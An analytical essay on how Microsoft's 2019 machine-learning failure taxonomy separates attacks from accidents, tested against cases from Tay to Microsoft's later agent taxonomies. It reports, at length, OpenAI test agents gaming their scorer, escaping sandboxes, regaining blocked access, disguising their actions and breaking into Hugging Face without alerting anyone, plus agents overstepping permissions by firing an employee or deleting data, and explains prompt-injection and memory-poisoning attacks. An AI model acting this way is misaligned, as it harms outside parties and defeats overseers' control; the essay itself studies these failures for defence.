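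Suppose the same messages had come from thousands of strangers, each being rude for fun. Training would have produced the same chatbot, but the failure would count as unintentional under the taxonomy because nobody was trying to subvert the system. It might be classified as distributional shift, if the public talked differently from Microsoft's testers, or as incomplete testing. Microsoft would need to know the senders' motives to classify the failure correctly, but could recognize that the design was unsafe without that information.

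Coordination affects which precautions work. A limit on how much Tay could learn from any one account would have restrained a lone troll, but a group could have spread its messages over many accounts. A filter for abusive words would have stopped both until the group changed its wording.

### Data that nobody meant to spoil

Data can be corrupted without an attacker. Ford and colleagues noticed that the public files of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of damaged photographs, were harder for models than they should have been. The files were JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to save space, though a person can hardly see the difference. When the researchers applied the damage themselves without compressing the images, one model correctly labelled 57% of those with the heaviest Gaussian noise, compared with 10% on the public files.

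The compression also distorted the comparison between models. Across all severities of Gaussian noise, a network trained on noise had an accuracy of 67.5% without the compression, 27 points higher than an ordinary network. On the compressed public files, its lead was less than four points. Anyone who relied on those files would have concluded that training on noise barely helps against noise. A saboteur trying to discredit the method might have wanted the same result, but here it was a side effect of a common file format. Because the compression damaged test data, it misled researchers about their models without harming the models.

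Accidents can corrupt training data as attacks do, but the taxonomy has an entry only for the attacks. In the warfarin experiment, an attacker needed about 40 false patient records. A clinic could create that many in a morning by entering daily doses in a field meant for weekly ones. A defence that discards records which disagree with the rest might catch these too. The clinic's errors would probably do less harm, because the attacker solved an optimisation problem to find the most damaging records.

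### Failures and their causes

In his reply to Ladkin, Pai separated faults in software from faults in its development. He also noted that the second could cause the first. He asked whether it was common to combine the two in one list, but he didn't say which entries he meant.

Incomplete testing (entry 17) is the clearest case of overlap between entries. Suppose a driverless car misreads a sign in fog, and its developers never tested it in fog. An incident responder could correctly file this under common corruption, because fog degraded the image; distributional shift, because the training images were clear; or incomplete testing, because a test would have exposed the problem before the car was on the road.

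The list of attacks mixes levels too, since poisoning is a method and a backdoor is what an attacker leaves behind.

This mixing of levels also blurs the line between attack and accident. The customer in the street-sign experiment tested her model and accepted it because none of her test images contained the trigger. An attacker took advantage of her incomplete testing. The taxonomy classifies incomplete testing as an accident, but it can come before either kind of failure.

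Overlap does little harm in a checklist, since an engineer only needs one of the three entries to remind her to test in fog. Overlap causes trouble when a company counts its incidents by entry, because one event may be counted three times. It is also a problem for lawyers, because listing the developers' omission beside the fog doesn't help them decide which to blame.

### "Formally correct but completely unsafe"

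The preprint's definition of an accident has two parts, which can be tested separately against the six entries. "Formally correct" can be read to mean that the system did well by the measure its designers gave it.

| Accident | Formally correct? | Completely unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Reward hacking | Yes, the agent earned its reward | Sometimes; an empty list hurts nobody |
| 13 Side effects | Yes, the robot delivered the box | Depends on what it broke |
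| 14 Distributional shift | No, the agents in the lava lost points | Yes, if the lava is real |
| 15 Natural adversarial examples | No, the label is wrong | Only if something depends on the label |
| 16 Common corruption | No, the label is wrong | Only if something depends on the label |
| 17 Incomplete testing | There is no outcome to judge | There is no outcome to judge |

Only reward hacking and side effects are formally correct in this sense. The description "completely unsafe" is also doubtful, because a classifier that only sorts holiday photos is not completely unsafe if it mistakes a blurred dog for a cat.

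The strict reading excludes most of the accidents. The looser reading, that the program ran as its programmers wrote it, would cover the blurred dog, but it would also cover a perturbation attack, in which the program runs exactly as written.

Even under the strict reading, the phrase fits some attacks well. When an attacker copies a model by solving equations, the service answers every query accurately, and those accurate answers make the theft possible. The outcome is formally correct but harms the owner. The definition works only with the unstated assumption that nobody was attacking. It would be clearer to define an unintentional failure as harm that a system causes without an adversary, and to keep the phrase for entries 12 and 13.

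### What an adversary changes

A defender of the taxonomy could accept that an attack and an accident can involve the same flaw in a model and still list them separately. An adversary looks for the worst case and changes her approach when a defence stops her, while natural conditions such as fog do neither. Anyone who tests a system or responds to an incident therefore needs to know which of the two they are dealing with.

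The noise formula shows how large the difference can be. Keep the noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ and suppose that a developer gradually improves a linear model:

| Errors in noise | Errors per million noisy images | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 0.00016% | 1.6 | 0.47 |

Halving the error rate halves the number of accidents but makes the perturbation an attacker needs only 11% longer. To double that length, the developer has to cut errors by a factor of about 6,000. A model can therefore handle bad weather well enough and still be nearly as easy to attack as before. The number of accidents depends on how many errors there are, but an attacker needs only one that she can reach and reuse.

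Defences against attacks are also harder to evaluate. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work because they disrupted the calculation that attackers used to find errors. The errors were still there, and other researchers found them with different methods. Hundreds of papers on such defences had appeared by early 2019, and Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose results a third party had confirmed. A test on a fixed set of foggy images is more reliable than a test against a fixed attack, because attackers can change their methods to get round a defence.

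A developer can test for accidents by running the system under realistic conditions and counting the errors, but testing for attacks requires people who know how the system's defence works and try to break it. The response to an incident also depends on its cause. Engineers can estimate how often a failure caused by fog will recur. After an attack, they should expect the attacker to return with a variation, and they may need to preserve the logs, block accounts and warn other companies that use the same model.

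The two kinds of test can still support each other. All the failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined also failed to improve accuracy on random noise, so a simple accident test would have exposed them. Passing that test would not have proved that a defence works against an attacker. Conversely, the fog and contrast results show that the same network can gain on one measure and lose on another.

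This defence of the two lists is strong for perturbations, where the attacker's search distinguishes an attack from an accident. It is weaker for Tay, because Microsoft needed to expect hostile messages whether or not anyone coordinated them. It also assumes that staff know whether they have an adversary, but they may not find this out until late.

Reward hacking is hard to classify because no attacker is involved, but training searches for whatever earns the most reward and will exploit a flaw in the reward much as an attacker would. When the designer of the sorting test rules out the empty list, the search can move on to 1, 1, 1. A developer who tests only typical conditions will miss such flaws, so she should test the reward as if somebody were trying to cheat it. If attacks are kept separate because they involve adaptive search, reward hacking arguably belongs with them, as do cases where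 AI agents look for ways around their restrictions without being told to.

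## Where does an AI system that breaks in on its own belong?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The 2019 taxonomy covers people who attack machine learning systems and machine learning systems that go wrong by themselves. In this case, the agents went wrong by themselves and attacked another company.

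### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. OpenAI could redact the investigators' text, but METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note.

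The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

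On 8 July, some agents found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they used for installing software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Most of these agents were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and altered another, though the alteration never reached a released product.

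Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Three days later, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but that it did not know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to one of its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What the agents were after

The two reports differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would check whether they had passed.

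Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a model would review the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how it worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags and passed.

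METR had AI analysts sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60, and solutions or records for roughly 30. Since most agents expressed both motives, the two reports differ less than they first appear to. The count is rough, and METR did not have time to check it in detail. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

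The agents' motive affects the remedy. If agents exploit a badly written reward, the designer can usually write a stricter one, as with the sorting test that accepted an empty list. Here the agents kept searching because they expected the scorer to be stricter than it was. A stricter scorer would have given more accurate results, but it might not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face.

### Filling in the taxonomy's columns

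Siva Kumar and colleagues define an intentional failure by the presence of an "active adversary". No outsider was attacking OpenAI's agents, and nobody at OpenAI asked for the break-in, so the failure was unintentional by the taxonomy's wording. OpenAI's summary of the incident is consistent with this, describing the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The closest entry in the taxonomy is reward hacking (entry 12), and OpenAI uses the same term for the behaviour. The behaviour seems to have come from training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI's research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind that model, it found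 that cheating had increased as training went on.

Some of the behaviour fits entry 12 badly. Agents on the board volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others would learn something about the scorer. One agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. It reasoned that it had almost no chance of passing anyway, because it had seen the flag by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to detect this. It therefore had little to lose by stopping, but an agent interested only in its own score would still have had no reason to do so. OpenAI's explanation is that the models had learned to collaborate in training, where they had an official tool for it, and kept doing so in a setting unlike training, which would be a distributional shift (entry 14).

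Side effects (entry 13) fits less well, because the robot in that entry's example breaks a vase that happens to be in its path, whereas these agents chose Hugging Face as a means to their goal.

The larger problem is that the taxonomy limits what someone can record after choosing an entry. The table applies the taxonomy's questions about attacks to the July incident.

| Question asked of an attack | Answer for July 2026 | Recorded for an accident? |
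|---|---|---|
| Did it compromise confidentiality? | Yes, agents obtained private data, credentials and source code | No |
| Did it compromise integrity? | Yes, agents altered a private code repository | No |
| Did it compromise availability? | Agents' traffic had already brought down an internal OpenAI service on 4 July | No |
| Did the intruder violate access? | Yes | No |

The "Compromises" column lists "Safety of the system" for every accident. The system that failed was OpenAI's, but most of the harm fell on Hugging Face. An incident responder who files the case under entry 12 therefore has nowhere to note what the agents took or changed, which is what Hugging Face most needs to know. The responder has nowhere to record access either, because the taxonomy fills in that column only for attacks.

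Filing it as an attack instead, probably under entry 11, which covers exploits of ordinary software flaws, would let her record all of this. But entry 11 describes an adversary who uses such flaws to make a machine learning system misbehave, and Hugging Face's servers are ordinary infrastructure. The label would also lead her to look for an outsider instead of examining the training in which the agents learned to cheat.

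The machine learning system is the victim in all eleven attacks and the source of the failure in the six accidents. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not provide for a system that causes the failure and has a victim of its own. The columns would be easy to fix by asking about confidentiality, integrity, availability and access for all 17 entries. Deciding whether such a system counts as an adversary is harder.

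### Similar incidents and faulty tests

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also broken out of tests. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It also reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Such escapes would also fall under reward hacking.

If a misconfigured test caused a break-in, more of the fault would lie with the people who set it up. Suppose an agent is told to attack a practice target, but a setup mistake leads it to a real company that it takes for part of the exercise. The agent has done what it was told, so reward hacking would be the wrong entry. Incomplete testing is the closest entry, but it fits only loosely because the mistake was in the test itself. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their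 task.

The company that the agent breaks into could not use its own logs to tell these two cases apart, because both would show up as unauthorized access.

### An accident with an operator

One view is that an adversary has to be a person. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read software blog, files the case under "accidental cyberattacks". OpenAI has said that its models acted without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent, but he was speaking of OpenAI, not its agents.

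The best argument for calling the event an accident is that it keeps attention on what OpenAI should have done. Courts can fine or jail a human attacker, and the prospect may deter her, but neither punishment works on an agent. If investigators name the agents as the attackers, they may pay less attention to the company that trained them, rewarded them for cheating and switched off their safeguards.

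The law supports the same conclusion, though this is awkward for Hugging Face, which had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. The access provision of the American anti-hacking act requires intent, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to break in. The act's provision on reckless damage, which Ballard Spahr had warned AI companies about, looks more relevant, but OpenAI could answer that it had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

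However, "accident" is a poor description of what the agents did. METR found that they often recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some gave their submissions to Hugging Face harmless-sounding descriptions. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into helping). But recognising that something was out of bounds seldom changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

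The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence of their intentions, though it may not reflect everything that drove their actions. Investigators of a human break-in often have less evidence of intent.

### An adversary for the purposes of defence

Others would count the agents as an adversary because of how they behave, regardless of what they are. The security chapter of OpenAI's report in effect does this. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and compares their conduct to coordinated attacks by human intruders. It advises other organisations to assume that models may look for new flaws and attack security controls.

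The argument rests on the difference between an attacker and a random fault, since only an attacker tries another way in when a defence stops her. OpenAI's agents had taken control of the internal software service in late June. OpenAI closed that route on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on the 7th, and by the 8th agents had found a different way to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A defender who had planned only for random faults would have been unprepared for any of this. She can plan for it without believing that the agents are conscious or hostile.

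The comparison is limited because these were separate runs that found each other's traces, rather than a single opponent returning with a plan. They also wasted a lot of effort. Some looked for a way through Hugging Face's network to the machines that hosted their own tasks, but found no evidence of one.

A company can also read its own agents' reasoning, retrain them and switch them off, which it can't do with a human intruder. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is OpenAI's own figure, and no independent group seems to have repeated the test. But a notice on a server would not deter a human intruder nearly as much, so an engineer who treats the agents purely as an adversary may overlook the easiest remedy.

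### Going by the effect

The third position is that intent is the wrong thing to ask about, at least at first. No source here fully holds this position, but OpenAI's new plan for handling incidents comes close. The company acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is drawing up triggers based on severity. If its monitors raise a serious alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

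Hugging Face's response is the best argument for this. It had to shut out the intruder, replace stolen credentials and rebuild damaged machines before anyone knew whether the attack came from a criminal or a test, and those steps were right in either case. Judging intent even hindered the response. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the guardrails on commercial AI models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed its logs with a freely downloadable model on its own hardware.

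OpenAI's earlier handling of its agents shows where the approach falls short. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the crash on 4 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the service. They revoked the credentials, had the service rebuilt, reported the flaw to its maker and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

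Those steps would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in, and the visible damage was an outage in one internal tool. But the agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how much that mattered. Repairing the service did nothing to address the cooperation, and agents were inside Hugging Face four days after testing resumed.

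A responder can use a failure's effect to judge how urgently to act, but before restarting the system she also needs to know what the agents were trying to do and why. OpenAI's planned triggers allow for this because they include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, even when neither has done any damage yet.

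## How has Microsoft redrawn the line since 2019?

Siva Kumar and colleagues called their taxonomy a living document, but in May 2026 the copy on Microsoft's site still had its original date, November 2019, and the same 17 entries. Microsoft took a different approach in two later documents, neither of which sorts failures by whether there was an attacker. Its Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, announced a classification of AI flaws in 2023. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy for AI agents in 2025.

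### Flaws graded by what they allow

In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three categories:

- *Inference manipulation* means changing a model's answer to a single request without changing the model. It covers injected commands and perturbed inputs.
- *Model manipulation* means tampering with training, through the data or through the code and settings.
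- *Inferential information disclosure* means using a model's answers to work out something about its training data, its weights or what other people have typed.

Most of the 2019 attacks fit into these categories. Microsoft's older rules still cover ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a model's weights from a badly configured storage account.

The classification defines each flaw as an ability, such as the ability to reconstruct training records. A flaw can therefore exist before anyone exploits it, and staff can grade it without knowing the intent of the person who found it. For example, the language model that completed a social security number has the same flaw whether a user finds the number by chance or on purpose.

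Microsoft still excludes most accidents. Under the 2023 announcement, a wrong answer is a vulnerability only if a clear change to a valid input consistently produces it and the error affects security. This rules out entry 15, in which someone searches unaltered images for ones the model gets wrong. Microsoft also excludes manipulated answers that only the attacker sees, which rules out the image classifier that counted squares in entry 6.

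Microsoft now grades prompt injection (instructions hidden in what a model reads) and input perturbation on the same scale. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to do something first, such as click a link. In the mildest case, the attacker can only influence the output.

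This scale suits an office assistant better than a classifier. An attacker who makes a skin classifier label a melanoma as harmless steals no data and uses no one else's privileges, so the flaw falls under the scale's mildest case, however ill the patient becomes. The 2019 threat-modelling guide rated perturbation attacks Critical or Important. In 2023, Microsoft still assigned a higher severity when a manipulated answer affected decisions about other users, but the current scale has no such row.

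The current tables also have no row for poisoning, although model manipulation was one of the three categories in 2023. Microsoft gives no reason for the omission. Its staff could still treat a poisoned model as ordinary tampering, and the company reserves the right to classify flaws that are not in the tables.

### Content problems without a severity

The classification now also covers harmful content. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* still used the original name in February 2025, but by December its rules for paying people who report AI flaws referred to "Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications".

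The eleven content categories include chemical and biological weapons, hate speech, self-harm and unfair treatment of particular groups. Microsoft attributes such content to "system malfunctions or malicious use", so an accident and an attack can fall into the same category. The fairness category also covers bias, which Adam Shostack was surprised to find almost entirely missing from the 2019 documents.

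Microsoft gives content problems no severity rating. It only decides whether a report is in scope, based on how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the system. Among in-scope reports, the classification gives staff no way to rank instructions for a nerve agent above an abusive joke. Microsoft describes this as an emerging area and may add ratings later. For now, the classification has the same gap as the 2019 companion documents, which rated attacks but not accidents.

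Two of the categories, false information in general and false information about elections, also depend on intent, because Microsoft limits them to content meant to mislead. It is therefore unclear whether a report about a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date would be in scope. Microsoft does not pay bounties for inaccurate or offensive answers from Copilot, its AI assistant, but people can report them separately as "AI derived harm".

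### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents as one stretch of text. Traditional software treats outside text as data, but AI systems don't separate conversation from instructions, as Microsoft explains in its advice on threat modelling. A stranger's text can therefore work as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions where a model will read them.

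Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send a confidential file to an outside address. The assistant should treat the instruction as part of the email's text. If it follows the instruction instead, it sends the file using the employee's permissions. She asked for nothing unusual, and the attacker has never logged in to the assistant.

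Prompt injection is called indirect or cross-domain when the instructions arrive through outside material. *EchoLeak* (2025) examines a real example in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim. The security group Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

Microsoft uses layered defences against indirect prompt injection. It marks untrusted text to separate it from instructions, runs detectors for injected commands, and blocks known ways of sending data out regardless of what the model does (Microsoft, 2025). It advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems to contain it.

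In 2023, Microsoft used the name "command injection", arguing that getting text into a prompt was not a flaw in itself because the text might be irrelevant and have no effect. That name also covered commands hidden in images. The current classification has returned to "prompt injection" but still requires the injected instructions to have a specific security impact.

The 2019 taxonomy has no entry for prompt injection. Reprogramming (entry 6) is the closest match in wording, because it describes a crafted input that gives the model a task its makers did not intend. But the attacker in entry 6 sends the query herself, and the threat-modelling guide's remedy is to disable her account, which in the email example would be the victim's account. The taxonomy also lists reprogramming as a threat only to integrity and availability, while the worst prompt injections expose confidential data.

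The attacker's position is closer to that in entry 7, the altered stop sign, but the car in that entry misreads the sign, whereas the assistant may read the email correctly and go wrong by obeying it. SQL injection against a database works in a similar way and would belong under ordinary software flaws (entry 11). But programmers can fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels, and a language model receives both through the same channel.

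An assistant could also make this mistake without an attacker. If a manager ends a memo to her staff with "please forward this to the whole department", an assistant meant only to summarise the memo might forward it. Under the 2019 taxonomy, the malicious email would count as an attack and the memo as an accident, although the weakness is the same in both cases.

### Three verdicts on membership inference

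Microsoft has changed how it classifies membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a record was in a model's training data. The 2019 taxonomy lists it as an attack on confidentiality. In the threat-modelling guide from the same month, Microsoft called it "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and gave it no rating. Microsoft now lists it among security vulnerabilities and rates it Moderate if the training data is confidential and Low if it is not.

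The guide's reasoning was that an attacker learns only that a record was included in the training data, not what the data contains. This argument is weak when inclusion is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on patients who have a certain disease. The leak is still a privacy problem when it has a security rating, but the rating gives the people who triage reports a reason to act.

Microsoft counts the flaw only if an attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but gives no numerical threshold. When half of the candidate records are in the training data, most of the records that an attacker flags may be in it too, but the same attack can produce mostly false alarms when few candidates are. A reviewer could therefore accept or reject the same report depending on what share of the candidates she assumed were in the training data.

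The other ratings for attacks that extract information have changed too:

| Attack | 2019 threat-modelling guide | Current classification |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Not rated | Moderate or Low |
| Recovering private training data | Important, or Critical for personal data | Important, Moderate or Low |
| Stealing a model | Important or Moderate | Critical, Important or Low |

In 2019, the highest rating for stealing a model was lower than the highest rating for recovering people's data. That order is now reversed, since stealing a confidential model can be rated Critical, while reconstructing confidential training records is rated Important at most. Microsoft does not explain the change. One possible reason is that a leading model is now worth far more than the small classifiers in the 2019 examples.

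### Two pillars for agents

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, is the closest thing to a successor to the 2019 taxonomy. Microsoft presents it as continuing that work, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is one of its authors. It lists 27 failures and divides them into security and safety failures. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agent system. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. The paper also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

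| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 failures, such as an organisation forgetting how to do work it has handed to agents | 6 failures, such as a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one |
| Existing | 7 failures, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 10 failures, such as cross-domain prompt injection |

The line between the pillars follows the kind of harm, which works very well for loss of data provenance, one of the existing security failures. In the example, agents pass classified data to one another and lose the label that marks it as classified. The last agent then shows the data to a user who is not allowed to see it. This counts as a security failure because the system has lost confidentiality, even though nobody attacked it. The 2019 taxonomy would have classed it as an accident and recorded only "safety of the system".

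"Excessive agency", which the white paper puts under security, is harder to place. Bryan and colleagues describe a manager who asks an agent for advice about an employee who is doing badly. The agent has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution, and dismisses the employee without asking the manager. There is no attacker in this case either, and the main harm is to a person, which suggests safety. One could argue that it belongs under security because the agent damaged the integrity of the personnel records. A more practical reason might be that the remedy is to restrict the agent's permissions, which is a security team's job.

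In the opposite case, an agent has to make sure new entries go into a database that is running out of storage, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. The data loss looks like a failure of integrity or availability, but Bryan and colleagues list it under safety because the agent put its objective ahead of users or other systems. If harm alone decided the pillar, the dismissal and the deletion could easily switch pillars.

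Several of the white paper's safety scenarios resemble the accidents of 2019:

| Scenario in the white paper | Closest accident in the 2019 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database's entries to make room for new ones | Side effects (13), with an element of reward hacking (12) |
| A laboratory agent produces a harmful compound while people are in the room | Side effects (13) |
| A user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table | Reward hacking (12), loosely |
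| An agent invents a melting point that is too high and damages equipment | None |
| An agent schedules meetings to suit American staff at the expense of everyone else | None |
| A user becomes attached to an agent and feels a loss when its personality is reset | None |

The deleted entries block the agent's task, like the vase in the robot's path. The case also fits the 2019 phrase "formally correct but completely unsafe" better than most of the original accidents, because deleting the entries lets the agent add new ones as instructed. The deleted table is a looser match, because the agent misunderstood an ambiguous instruction rather than exploiting a faulty reward. Both 2019 entries cover only reinforcement learning systems, so a strict reading would exclude all three cases.

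The white paper's scenarios with no match in the 2019 list are mostly harms to people or organisations from an agent that runs more or less as built. The white paper omits natural adversarial examples, incomplete testing and common corruptions such as fog. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying models unless using agents adds something new. The newer taxonomy therefore supplements the 2019 list and can't replace it.

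### Misalignment as an effect

The white paper separates what can go wrong from the effects. It lists eight effects, including agent misalignment, in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want. According to Bryan and colleagues, this can happen "benignly", through problems in the data or the model, or because of an attack. An investigator could therefore record that an agent was misaligned before knowing why. Under the 2019 taxonomy, she first had to decide whether the failure was an attack or an accident.

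The detailed entries don't reflect this. Bryan and colleagues list misalignment as a possible effect of all six novel security failures, each of which involves an attacker, but of none of the four novel safety failures. The agent that emptied its database is an obvious candidate, since no user wanted that, but its entry lists only harm to users and loss of trust. Someone who searched the entries for misalignment would conclude that it always comes from an attack.

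The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this taxonomy better than the older one. "Insufficient isolation" covers an agent that can reach systems outside its intended scope, and one of the eight effects is impact outside the intended environment, whether "benign or adversarial". A responder could record both without deciding whether the agents counted as attackers. She would still have trouble applying the definition of a security failure, because it concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability in the agent system itself, and the stolen data and altered code belonged to another company.

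### What a year of testing changed

Microsoft released version 2.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces seven additions:

| Addition | What happens | Closest 2019 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component that agents download, such as a plugin, contains instructions that change their behaviour | Supply chain (9) |
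| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly replace the agent's final goal | Reprogramming (6) |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another agent believes it | None |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that works through a screen follows instructions that a person would not notice | Physical adversarial example (7), loosely |
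| Session context contamination | Material that an adversary introduces early in a long session biases the agent's later reasoning | Poisoning (2), loosely |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into standard ways of connecting models to tools | Software dependencies (11), loosely |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals how it works, including its tools or the structure of its system prompt | Model stealing (5), loosely |

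Microsoft does not assign the additions to pillars in the announcement, but by their descriptions all seven are security failures, and none resembles the unintentional failures in the 2019 taxonomy. The first six involve an adversary or a compromised component. The seventh can also happen when a curious user asks, but the result is still a loss of confidentiality.

The first version drew heavily on interviews and predictions about future systems, while the second draws on twelve months of attacks by Microsoft's own testers. A team that spends a year attacking agents will mostly discover new kinds of attack and is unlikely to notice an organisation gradually losing the ability to keep its own accounts. The lack of new safety failures may therefore reflect the method more than how often agents fail without an attacker.

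The other reasons for the update also concern security. The open-source agent framework OpenClaw launched in January 2026, and within a week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords and similar credentials. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, had become widespread, and researchers published 99 security flaws in related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into products.

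The testers most often succeeded by bypassing the steps where a person is supposed to approve an agent's action. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable entry point, consistent with the first version's description of it as potentially the most significant failure for agents. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which an agent stores a malicious instruction and acts on it later.

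A small experiment in the 2025 white paper shows the danger of giving an AI assistant memory. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o and sent it one email containing a harmful instruction for it to remember. The instruction applied to messages about the company's code, and the assistant followed it for four of the ten test emails on that subject. In the other six cases, it had not checked its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to check its memory first, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. A developer might make the same change simply to get better replies. The assistant handled unrelated emails correctly throughout, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem, just as testing on clean images doesn't expose a backdoor (entry 10).

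The first version classed prompt injection, memory poisoning and failures of human approval as "existing". None of the six "novel" security failures appears among the main findings a year later, so novelty was a poor guide to what testers would exploit. Microsoft writes that the tests confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but doesn't say which were falsified. It also uses phrases such as "very high frequency" instead of giving the number of tests or their success rates, so outsiders cannot compare one failure with another.

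The seventh addition conflicts with the Security Response Center's position on system prompts. In 2023, the Center listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability. In the current classification, it is "not considered to be a vulnerability", but the Red Team reports that many of its most damaging attacks depended on learning such details first. Both positions are defensible. A leaked prompt may do little harm in a simple chatbot, and the Center grades reported flaws mainly by their direct impact. But a researcher who reports only the first step of an attack on an agent may be told that it is not a vulnerability.

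### Intent in threat modelling

Microsoft still considers intent in its advice on threat modelling, but differently from the 2019 taxonomy. It writes that teams must also account for "accidental misuse", in which people trust a wrong answer or use a system for something it was not built for. In the 2019 taxonomy, accidents were failures of the system or its testing, whereas accidental misuse is the user's mistake, though the design may encourage it.

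The same advice includes a way to rank accidents, which the 2019 companion documents lacked. Teams should prioritize failures by severity and use likelihood only to choose the response, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may still happen thousands of times a day. Rare but severe failures may need human review, and frequent ones need automatic controls.

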